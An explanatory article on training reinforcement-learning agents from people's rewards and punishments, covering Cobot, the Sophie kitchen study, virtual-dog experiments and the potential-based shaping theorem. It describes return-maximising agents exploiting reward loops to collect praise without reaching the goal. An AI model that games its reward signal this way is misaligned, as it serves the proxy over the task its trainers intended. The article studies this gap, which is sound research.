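# Interactive shaping: training agents on a person's rewards, and why the result may not be optimal

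## How training on a person's rewards differs from ordinary reinforcement learning

Interactive shaping teaches a software agent or a robot through a person's approval and disapproval. The person watches the agent act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent receives each key press as a positive or negative number and uses it to adjust its later behaviour. The person must be able to judge how well the agent does the task, but doesn't need to know how to program or do the task themselves. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Tetris, balance poles, control robots and make conversation in an online chat room.

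Interactive shaping uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numeric rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the rule that produces the rewards, whereas in interactive shaping a person gives them. Much of the theory relies on assumptions that do not hold when a person gives the rewards.

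### States, actions, return and value

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in a state s, such as the position and speed of a car, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a), which is a single number. A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose an action a = π(s) in each state.

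Standard algorithms do not look for the policy with the best next reward. They look for the one with the best return, the sum of all future rewards, in which each reward shrinks with its distance in time:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic. At γ = 1 a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as one now. For values in between, a reward's weight falls quickly with delay. A reward ten steps ahead counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.9, and about 3 per cent as much at γ = 0.7.

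Three further quantities follow from the return. The action value is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

The state value is the same expectation when the first action also comes from the policy: V^π(s) = Q^π(s, π(s)). The advantage is the difference between the two:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

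A positive advantage means that the agent would do better by taking action a once in state s and then following its policy again. An optimal policy earns the highest possible return from every state, so no action has a positive advantage under it.

Tasks also differ in whether they end. An episodic task stops when the agent reaches a certain state, often a goal or a failure, and then starts again. Reward from the new episode does not count towards anything the agent did in the old one. A continuing task never stops, so any later reward can count towards earlier behaviour, discounted by γ.

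### The trainer's signal, and the word "shaping"

The usual definition of interactive shaping comes from W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists who developed much of the field at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they describe a person watching the agent's behaviour and giving rewards through some interface. The agent receives each reward as a number with a time stamp, which matters because the agent has to work out which behaviour each reward was for.

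A person can give rewards through almost any interface. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (Knox and Stone) mentions push-buttons, a spoken "yes" or "no" and facial expressions. In the experiments reported in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), trainers needed only two keys on a keyboard. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one of them. The trainers did not know how the agents learned, and for each task at least a quarter of them could not program.

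A teacher could instead demonstrate the task by controlling the agent, but only if they can perform the task themselves. Flying a helicopter, even in simulation, takes an expert, and a robot may have more moving parts than one person can control. Judging the agent's behavior takes less skill, as Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) point out in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*.

The term "shaping" causes confusion because it has two meanings. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for training an animal by rewarding successively better approximations of the desired behaviour. A trainer might first reward a dog for turning towards a hoop, then only for walking up to it, and finally only for jumping through it. Researchers in reinforcement learning later used the word more narrowly, to mean adding an extra reward F to the reward R that the environment already supplies, so that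 the agent learns from R′ = R + F. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) call this reward shaping in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. The extra reward can come from a formula that a programmer worked out in advance, so nobody has to watch the agent.

Interactive shaping takes its name from Skinner's use of the word "shaping", but its definition does not require the trainer to work in stages. It overlaps with reward shaping, which adds an extra term F to the task's reward, when a person's key presses serve as F. Otherwise the two are different, and a mathematical result about one may not hold for the other.

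### Late, sparse and changing

A written reward function returns a number at every step, without delay, and its rule stays fixed throughout training. A person giving rewards at a keyboard leaves some steps unrewarded, responds after a delay, and changes how they judge the agent as training goes on.

Human reward comes late because people take time to react. Knox and Stone assumed in 2009 that trainers take at least 0.2 seconds to respond, which published measurements support, and they allowed for delays of up to 0.6 seconds. Their Mountain Car agents acted about every 0.15 seconds, so an agent had taken one to four more actions by the time the reward arrived. Their Tetris agents placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to single moves.

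Human reward can come sooner than reward from a coded function. A reward function for draughts typically gives zero until the game ends, and the learning algorithm must then work out which earlier moves deserve credit. A person can punish a bad move immediately because they foresee where it leads. Knox and colleagues conjectured, but had not yet tested, that human feedback therefore reflects an action's long-term worth more than its immediate effect. If they are right, the feedback resembles an action value more than a reward, although the agent receives it as a reward.

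Sparsity also differs. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, point out that a task reward is sparse in that it rarely distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Mountain Car gives −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, whichever way the agent pushes. Each human signal does distinguish good from bad, but the trainer may give few signals. An ordinary algorithm treats a reward of zero like any other value, but a trainer's silence is hard to interpret because the trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone. The agents that Knox and Stone built in 2009 skip the learning update at any step without a signal.

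Finally, trainers may change how they reward the agent, demanding more for the same reward as it improves. From watching trainers, Knox and colleagues add that most accept a range of behaviour rather than having one exact policy in mind. That range can widen when trainers grow bored or shrink when the agent does better than they expected. In 2009 the evidence for this drift was thin, consisting of intuition, informal observation and experience with Cobot, a chat-room agent described below. But if the drift is real, an algorithm that assumes a fixed reward function has no way to correct for it.

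### The learning objective and the task objective

Lateness, sparsity and drift are practical problems that a careful designer can allow for. A deeper difference is that a trainer's key presses are imperfect evidence of the task the trainer has in mind. In an ordinary MDP, the reward function, discount factor and rules of the environment determine which policies are optimal. Knox and colleagues call such reward "flawless by definition", because the best policy under it is optimal for the MDP as written, even if it looks foolish.

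In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone distinguish two objectives. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and the agent has no access to it. The learning objective is the quantity the algorithm maximises, and the agent's designer chooses it. Suppose a trainer's task objective is for a robot to come to her. She rewards each action that brings it closer and withholds reward for the rest. One possible learning objective is the expected sum of all the reward she will give in future. Knox and Stone warn that in some settings, a robot that maximises this sum will not do what she wants.

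A policy is MDP-optimal if it maximises the return from the rewards the agent is trained on, and task-optimal if it is best at the task the trainer has in mind. The two coincide when a hand-written reward function is correct, so most textbooks don't need to distinguish them. When the rewards come from a person, whether the two coincide has to be established case by case. Knox's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, makes this agreement the criterion of success, so a solution to interactive shaping must turn human reward into an objective that, when maximised, generally leads to the behaviour the trainer wants.

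An agent can therefore do the task badly for two reasons, and its behaviour may look similar in both cases. It may be bad at maximising its learning objective, in which case a better algorithm or longer training should help. Or it may maximise the objective very well, but the objective doesn't match the task. Longer training won't help then, because the agent is already close to the best policy for that objective.

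The trainer's rewards don't fully define the learning objective, so the designer has to supply the rest, including the discount factor γ. A key press has a sign and a time, but it doesn't specify how much weight the agent should give to rewards that may come later. The designer has to choose that weight, since the trainer has usually never heard of γ.

Researchers studying interactive shaping need a task objective they can measure, so they tell the trainers what to aim for. In 2009, Knox and Stone asked their trainers to aim for the highest score under the game's own reward function, which the agents did not learn from. Outside the laboratory there is usually no such score, so the trainer has to judge the result.

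### Human reward in place of a task reward, or on top of one

In those 2009 experiments, human reward replaced the MDP's task reward, so the trainer alone determined what counted as good behaviour. This suits tasks for which nobody can write a reward function, and it lets trainers teach whatever they prefer, even if they change their minds halfway. It also means no other signal corrects the trainer's mistakes. Knox and colleagues report that agents trained on human reward alone learned much faster at first than agents trained on the task reward, but in some cases levelled off at lower performance.

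Other designers add human reward to an existing task reward. In an early example, Thomaz and Breazeal's agent in a simulated kitchen learned at each step from the sum of the two. In this approach, the task is defined independently of the trainer, and the person's signals are meant to speed up learning. However, adding them can change which policies are optimal. Knox and colleagues therefore require that, long after the trainer has stopped, the optimal policies be the same as under the task reward alone. Potential-based shaping, a particular form of the extra term F, guarantees this. The guarantee does not apply when human reward is used alone, because there is no written task reward whose optimal policies could be preserved.

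### Cobot

According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobot was the first software agent to learn from both human reward and punishment. It lived in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world with 4,836 active user accounts at the time of the experiment. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public chat space that usually held between five and twenty users. At first it responded only when someone addressed it. In May 2000, its makers let it act unprompted and gave users a way to train it (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2000).

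Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start a "roll call" (a local word game in which users declare that they share some sentiment) in one of two ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone present could type *reward* or *punish*. Cobot also counted gestures customary there, such as *hug* and *spank*, as weaker signals. Cobot had no task reward, since nobody could have written down when a remark is amusing. Knox and Stone list Cobot's discount factor as 0.7, while programmers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9.

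Cobot had many trainers who disagreed, so it learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room. This kept each learning problem small and prevented the few users who trained Cobot heavily from imposing their preferences on everyone else.

Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions of its own accord and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, so at most about one action in twenty drew a response. Of these users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer, and only 15 gave 50 or more. For the great majority of users, Cobot learned almost nothing, and its policy stayed close to random.

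Cobot did learn from a few committed users. "User M" supplied 594 events, nearly a fifth of the total, and Cobot's policy for this user came to choose roll calls with probability 0.99. "User S" supplied only 69 events and preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for User S chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for each action under random choice. When either user entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted noticeably towards that user's preferences. Some policies also depended on circumstances. For example, "User O" seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

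By the usual measure, however, the experiment failed. A reinforcement learning agent should collect more reward as it improves, but Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues offer two explanations in *Cobot*. One is that users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by September. The other is that satisfied users stopped bothering to respond. The feedback from Users M and S supports the second explanation, since both gave less feedback of either kind as Cobot's behaviour moved towards what they had rewarded. But they may simply have been losing interest, and the data cannot exclude that. In either case, the reward a human-trained agent collects is a poor measure of its performance.

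Isbell and colleagues turned to other measures and found that the ranking of actions in Cobot's policy for User M agreed almost perfectly with the ranking in User M's rewards. This is good evidence that Cobot learned to match those rewards. However, the makers' stated aim was an agent whose actions people would find useful, interesting or entertaining, and the rewards were the experiment's only measure of that.

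### A corridor with four cells

Cobot's setting combines all the difficulties, but a much smaller example can isolate one of them. A corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The agent can move right or left, except in cell 1, where it can only move right. The episode ends when it enters cell 4. The trainer wants the agent to reach cell 4 in the fewest moves, and gives +1 for each move to the right and −0.5 for each move to the left.

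| Cell | Move | Next cell | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | right | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | left | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | right | 4 (episode ends) | +1 |
| 3 | left | 2 | −0.5 |

This trainer is better than any real one. The rewards come immediately after every move, never change, and always have the right sign, positive for a step towards the goal and negative for a step away from it. The task-optimal policy is to move right in every cell. The agent's designer must choose γ before we can work out whether that policy is also MDP-optimal.

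## What trainers express by reward and punishment

The corridor table lists the trainer's signals as "human reward", but that is only one interpretation of them. A +1 could be an amount for the agent to collect, a judgment of the move, or a comment on how much the agent has improved. The agent's designer has to choose one of these meanings before the agent can learn anything.

### Five interpretations of a signal

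Cell 3 of the corridor is enough to tell the main candidates apart. Suppose an untrained agent always turns back at cell 3, so it never reaches cell 4, while a trained agent moves right in every cell. Suppose the trainer values arrival in cell 4 at 1, discounted by γ = 0.9 for each step of delay.

The signal may be a reward. The trainer is then writing a reward function one key press at a time, and the agent should maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards. The simplest such function gives 1 for the move into cell 4 and 0 for everything else. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Social is special* that psychologists have often made a similar assumption about praise and punishment between people, treating them like any other outcomes that the learner seeks or avoids.

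The signal may instead be an action value, which already includes future reward. Moving right from cell 3 is worth 1, while moving left is worth 0.81 because an agent that then moves right twice still arrives, two steps later. The agent should pick the action with the highest value without adding later signals, which would count future reward twice. Knox and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they conjectured that trainers judge a move by its consequences.

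If the signal is an advantage, it depends on the agent's current policy. The untrained agent would have kept turning back forever, so moving right has an advantage of 1. The trained agent would have moved right anyway, so moving right now has an advantage of 0, and turning back has an advantage of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19.

A label indicates only whether a move matches the policy the trainer wants, and the same move gets the same label however well the agent is behaving overall. A comparison ranks one piece of behaviour above another without setting a threshold between good and bad. A trainer can make comparisons openly, by choosing between two recordings, or privately, by judging the current attempt against the last one.

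| Interpretation | Right, untrained agent | Left, untrained agent | Right, trained agent | Left, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action value (best policy) | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Advantage | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Label | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Comparison | better than left | worse than right | better than left | worse than right |

Every interpretation in the table ranks the right button above the left, so an experiment with a single choice between the two could not distinguish them. The interpretations differ on the sign of a signal, whether it should change as the agent improves, and whether the agent should add signals together. Experimenters therefore need tasks with several steps and agents whose behaviour changes.

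### Praise in the kitchen, and hints about the next move

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie moved flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray between a shelf, a table and an oven, in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. The trainer could drag the mouse at any moment to send a number between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to attach the number to it. The instructions described both kinds of message as feedback. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from rewards, with a discount factor of γ = 0.75. All but one of the trainers taught Sophie the task.

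The study, which had no control group, compared what people did with what the algorithm assumes they do. One mismatch was in the sign of the signals. On average, 69.8 per cent of a trainer's signals were positive. Most trainers already gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so praise for the robot's improvement does not fully explain the imbalance. Knox and Stone, who call the balance of positive to negative signals "reward positivity", also describe a general human bias towards positive reward.

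Thomaz and colleagues suggest two causes. Trainers may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have stopped punishing it because it showed no immediate reaction. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for design. Making the robot visibly undo a punished action should lead trainers to punish it more if the lack of reaction was the cause, but not if they simply prefer to encourage it.

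Thomaz and colleagues interpret some signals as guidance, meaning roughly "use this next", a use that no row of the table covers. When Sophie faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray standing on it, although nothing Sophie had just done to those objects could have deserved a reward. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the object-specific signals were about the object Sophie had last used. The algorithm ignored the object and credited every signal to Sophie's previous action, so trainers who meant to suggest the next action reinforced the last one instead. Many trainers noticed that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped doing it.

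### Rewards meant as messages

The kitchen study shows that trainers break the algorithm's assumptions, but it wasn't designed to find which assumptions would fit them better. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, built a task that separates rewards from labels. A virtual dog walks on a three-by-three grid of tiles, from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top, and a garden fills the other four tiles. After each move, the trainer sets a slider that runs from an electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers coded these responses from −1 to 1.

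The test depends on a positive circuit, a repeatable loop of behaviour whose rewards add up to more than zero. Suppose a trainer gives a dog +0.5 for each correct step, −0.5 for each step in the garden and +0.5 for leaving it. A dog that walks up, up, right, down, down, left returns to its starting point with four praises and two scoldings, a total of +1. If the dog treats the signals as labels, the total is irrelevant and it learns the route to the house. If it maximises return, it has a reason to repeat the loop and never enter the house. Someone who thinks of rewards as incentives should therefore avoid creating such loops, for instance by rewarding only arrival at the house.

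In the first experiment, 39 people judged all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog so that no dog had a history. Their signals around the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. They also seemed to understand that a dog would accept some punishment in return for more praise, since 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The count of 35 comes from a longer 2019 article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, which reports on the same 39 people and adds several new experiments.

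The average combines two styles of training. One group of 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the label interpretation predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that took the dog away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this state training, because the signal depends on where the dog ends up rather than on whether the move was right. Confusion about the task explains little of this, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing what the dog should learn. State training is worse than labelling for a dog that maximises return, because the dog can collect praise by pacing back and forth on the path.

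The trainers in this experiment showed no positive bias. Their signals averaged −0.03, which is not reliably different from zero. They had to judge every move in a fixed set, many of them wrong, whereas the kitchen trainers chose when to respond. Positive bias may therefore come partly from which moves people choose to respond to, and not only from leniency in judging them.

The scale mixed incentives, such as a biscuit, with messages, such as "good dog", so it may not have measured either one clearly. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and half used one with only scolding and praise. The signals of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second contained at least one positive circuit, so the labels on the scale made no detectable difference.

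A trainer might create a loop by accident and close it once the dog starts exploiting it. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 540 people train agents that actually learned from their signals, over ten game days of at most ten steps each. In the three versions of the experiment, each with 180 people, the agent was either a dog that sometimes moved at random, a dog that never did, or a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Within each version, the researchers compared six learning algorithms, four that maximised return and two that treated each signal as evidence about which policy the trainer wanted.

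Trainers taught all the agents to stay on the path. In the version where the dog sometimes moved at random, they could teach the whole route to the agents that looked for evidence of the trainer's policy, but not to those that maximised return. The return-maximising agents collected rewards along the path without going into the house. The evidence-based agents had the same advantage in the other two versions. Trainers did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps more when an agent was exploiting them than when it was not. Agents that planned ahead using a model of the grid exploit loops more efficiently, yet in the first version trainers gave them slightly larger rewards for these steps. Ho and colleagues conclude that the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder people found it to train.

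A simulated teacher could teach all six algorithms in ten days by rewarding the final step highly and moderately punishing entering the garden or walking backwards. The return-maximising agents failed with human trainers because of a mismatch between the rewards and punishments people gave and how the agents used them.

The case that people *intended* their rewards as messages is a little weaker, because a trainer who thought in incentives but never worked out why the dog kept turning back would also go on rewarding it in the same way. The question about dogs' preferences partly addresses this for the first experiment, though a person can know that a dog likes a sequence of treats without seeing that the sequence can repeat. Some independent support comes from *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), which found that people expect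 a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. If punishment worked only as an incentive, the harmless version should be much weaker.

### The same step after different histories

Neither labels nor action values under the best policy depend on how the agent has been behaving. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used another virtual dog to test whether the same is true of people's feedback. Online participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They watched three walks from the same starting point and rated every step on a slider, coded from −50 to 50.

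The dog followed a script, so the ratings did not affect its behavior. In the third walk, it always took a detour that avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. The groups differed only in what the dog did in the first two walks. It cut straight through the green tiles for one group, took the same detour for another, and took the shortest permitted route for the third. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third walk, which was the same in all three groups.

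| Dog's first two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 |
| The detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Ratings after the bad walks differed reliably from those in each of the other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Feedback that depends on the agent's current policy is called policy-dependent, and an algorithm that assumes people always rate a given action the same way will misinterpret it.

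MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a model of such feedback. It predicts the reward after the bad walks but fits the rest of the table less well. A dog that has always taken the detour is following its policy, so the step has an advantage of zero, yet trainers gave it −18.3. The model predicts the largest punishment for the dog that had known the shortest route and abandoned it, but that dog's punishment was milder on average, though the difference could be chance. Trainers seem to have judged the step against the route they wanted as well as against the dog's record. They also disagreed with one another. In the group whose dog improved, the mean is so far below the median that some people must have punished the improvement.

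### Feedback that fades

If people reward improvement, their praise should shrink once there is nothing left to improve. Professional animal trainers learn to do this deliberately. MacGlashan and colleagues describe three techniques these trainers use: diminishing feedback, which means giving less reward for a good action as the animal adopts it; giving stronger feedback for larger changes in behavior; and rewarding an imperfect action at first but punishing it later.

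All three follow from the definition of the advantage. When an agent chooses its actions with probabilities π(s, a), the value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by those probabilities:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(s, a)Q^π(s, a)

As the probability of a good action approaches 1, this average approaches the action's value, so the action's advantage (its value minus the average) approaches zero. Three actions with values 1, 2 and 3 illustrate the last technique. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 while the agent nearly always chooses the worst action, and about −1 once it nearly always chooses the best. A trainer who gave exact advantages as feedback would never praise an agent that already behaved optimally.

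Real trainers do reduce their rewards over time, but much less than this. Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog for eight game days. The dog followed a script in which its walks improved until they were perfect on days six and seven, and on day eight it walked the six-step loop. Rewards for correct steps fell over the days but stayed positive. The loop still received +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

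The 2019 article extended the training for another 41 people, whose dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row. When the dog then walked the loop, its total reward averaged +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. This loop had roughly stopped yielding a net reward, although shorter loops may still have yielded one. Yet the estimated reward for an intermediate step was still about 0.43 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Trainers kept rewarding the dog even though they recognized its progress. In the eight-day experiment, their ratings of its ability closely followed its scripted ability, with an average correlation of 0.95.

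These numbers fall between the predictions. Feedback should not have shrunk at all if trainers were giving labels or fixed rewards, and it should have disappeared if they were giving exact advantages. Fatigue is another possible cause, because a tired trainer might move the slider less far. But fatigue can hardly explain why, in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people who had seen only two short walks gave the same step opposite signs depending on what the dog had done before. That experiment is therefore better evidence of policy-dependent feedback than any decline over time.

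In the kitchen, by contrast, the number of signals per action rose during the first three quarters of training, though Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session. Trainers said in interviews that they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. This doesn't contradict the dog experiments, which required a response to every move and so could only detect a change in the size of the feedback. A trainer might well respond more often with smaller rewards. Still, the kitchen result means a designer can't count on signals becoming rarer as the agent improves.

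### Why silence is ambiguous

Trainers can mean opposite things by silence. It signals mild disapproval when a trainer withholds reward from wrong moves, but approval when a trainer is fading rewards, as owners do when they stop praising a well-trained dog. A kitchen trainer who gave up punishing because the robot seemed not to notice may have strongly disliked what it was doing.

The designer's interpretation of the signals determines how the agent treats a step that received none. If signals are rewards, silence is a reward of 0, which is worse than an earlier +1 but better than a punishment. An agent that averages these zeros with earlier praise will lower its estimate of a good move when a satisfied trainer stops responding. If signals are advantages, 0 means that the agent should keep its current behaviour, which suits a satisfied trainer but not one who disapproves in silence. If signals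 are labels, silence is evidence only if the agent has information about the trainer's habits. SABL, an algorithm discussed later, can estimate those habits from the trainer's behaviour.

We can't learn from the dog experiments how common each kind of silence is. Participants had to respond before the next move, whereas a person with a keyboard and a moving robot can be silent without having decided anything. "Do nothing" was a marked point on the slider that participants could choose deliberately, and in the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, only 10.5 per cent of responses lay close to it.

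### Which interpretation fits, and how far the results generalise

The idea that people give rewards meant to be summed fits trainers' behavior worst. Trainers left positive circuits open even while watching agents exploit them. Plain action values don't fit well either, because they would still give +0.81 for a step backwards in the corridor, which real trainers punish. In the eight-day experiment, rewards grew as the dog got closer to the house, as discounted values would, which hints that people do take the future into account. Among the 41 people who trained for longer, this increase was too small to be reliable.

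Interpreting feedback as labels explains why the 15 people marked moves as correct or incorrect, and why agents succeeded when they treated signals as evidence about the trainer's policy. It does not explain state training, fading rewards or the change of sign. Interpreting feedback as the advantage explains the change of sign and the direction of the fading, but not why people keep praising a perfect dog. Comparison also fits the change of sign, if trainers were ranking the dog's last walk against its earlier ones. The evidence for comparison is indirect, because nobody in these experiments was asked to choose between two behaviours. Guidance signals fit none of the five interpretations and probably need a separate channel.

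People may also use reward and punishment as both an incentive and a message. Ho and colleagues note that reward and punishment are not arbitrary signs. Nobody would expect a dog to understand shocks as "correct" and treats as "wrong", so even the meaning of a message depends on whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. When a task consists of a single action, the incentive and the message are the same signal.

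These findings come from small, artificial settings. The main dog task had only nine tiles and was designed to contain a tempting loop, so the share of people who created circuits there is weak evidence of how often they arise elsewhere. The virtual dogs had no preferences of their own, whereas a real dog may be tired or want to play in the flowers. Ho and colleagues chose dogs because people are familiar with them but do not expect them to think in sophisticated ways, and their experiments never presented the learner as a robot or a computer program. The kitchen study did present it that way and used a much larger task, but it had only 18 trainers, who on average reported more experience with machine learning than the general public is likely to have.

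The qualitative findings are more likely than the percentages to hold in other settings. People created positive circuits whether they were training dogs or a child, and whether the scale used biscuits or praise. But reward positivity was strong in the kitchen experiment and absent from the first dog experiment. A designer who needs to know the balance of positive and negative signals should measure it with the agent's actual interface and trainers.

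## Why human reward carries no guarantee of an optimal policy

Most of the people who trained virtual dogs left open a loop in which a reward-maximising dog could collect praise forever. Programmers who write extra rewards by hand have made the same mistake. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that only one form of extra reward is certain to preserve the optimal policies whatever the task. Each state is assigned a number, and the extra reward is the discounted number for the state the agent enters minus the number for the state it leaves. A person's praise and punishment rarely have that form.

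### The theorem

Let M be an MDP with task reward R. A designer adds an extra reward F(s, a, s′), which the agent receives when it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The new MDP, M′, has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as M, but its reward is R + F. The extra reward is potential-based if some potential function Φ, which assigns one number to each state, satisfies this equation for every transition:

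F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automatic feature selection, restates both halves of the theorem. If F is potential-based, every policy optimal in M′ is also optimal in M (sufficiency). If F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no policy optimal in M′ is optimal in M (necessity).

When γ = 1, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, where the episode ends and no reward follows. The equation does not have to hold for steps out of that state.

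Φ can be any bounded function. A designer who gives high potentials to the wrong states may slow the agent's learning, but the optimal policies stay the same.

### Why the added terms cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards contribute this sum to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so does every later pair. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps only the two ends remain:

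γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's starting state and not on its actions.

The same sum applies from any state s, whichever action the agent takes there, so every action value in that state shifts by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

If three actions have values 5, 3 and −2 in a state with potential 4, their new values are 1, −1 and −6. The best action is still the best by the same margin. The state's value also shifts by −Φ(s), so the advantages do not change.

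In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) proves the result with the Bellman equation, which sets Q*, the best action value in M, equal to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives the Bellman equation for M′, whose solution is Q* − Φ. Klassen adds that the shift by −Φ(s) holds for every policy, including bad ones. A policy that falls slightly short of the optimum in M′ therefore falls short by the same amount in M, which matters because a learning agent often stops before it reaches the optimum.

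### Potential-based shaping as a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains what these extra rewards do during learning. After each step, Q-learning compares its estimated value for the action just taken with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then moves the estimate by a fraction of the difference, called the error.

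Wiewiora compares two Q-learning agents, one that receives potential-based rewards and one that instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates throughout learning.

To see why, suppose both agents move left from cell 3 to cell 2 in the corridor. The task reward is −1 per move, γ = 1, and Φ is minus the number of moves to cell 4, so cells 1 to 4 have potentials −3, −2, −1 and 0.

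The shaped agent starts with every estimate at 0. It receives −1 for the move and a shaping reward of −2 − (−1) = −1, so its error is −2. The other agent starts with estimates of −1 in cell 3 and −2 in cell 2. It receives only the −1 for the move, so its error is also −1 + (−2) − (−1) = −2. In general, the terms γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) enter the shaped agent's error through its reward and the other agent's error through its starting estimates.

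The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The agents therefore behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between estimates, as most agents do. This includes agents that always take the action with the highest estimate and agents that do so except for occasional random moves.

Potential-based rewards therefore give the agent initial guesses, which it then corrects through experience of the task. A designer who knows Φ could enter those guesses before training, so nobody would need to watch the agent.

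Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once. The theorem concerns only which policies are optimal, so a designer can't infer from it that the agent will learn faster.

Wiewiora's proof applies to agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks. The review cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning in deep networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

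### The end of an episode

In an episodic task, the sum stops after a finite number of steps, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. It depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence. Suppose γ = 1 and a maze has two exits, worth 5 and 4 under the task reward. If the exits have potentials 0 and 3, the shaped totals are 5 and 7, each minus the starting potential, so the agent learns to take the worse exit.

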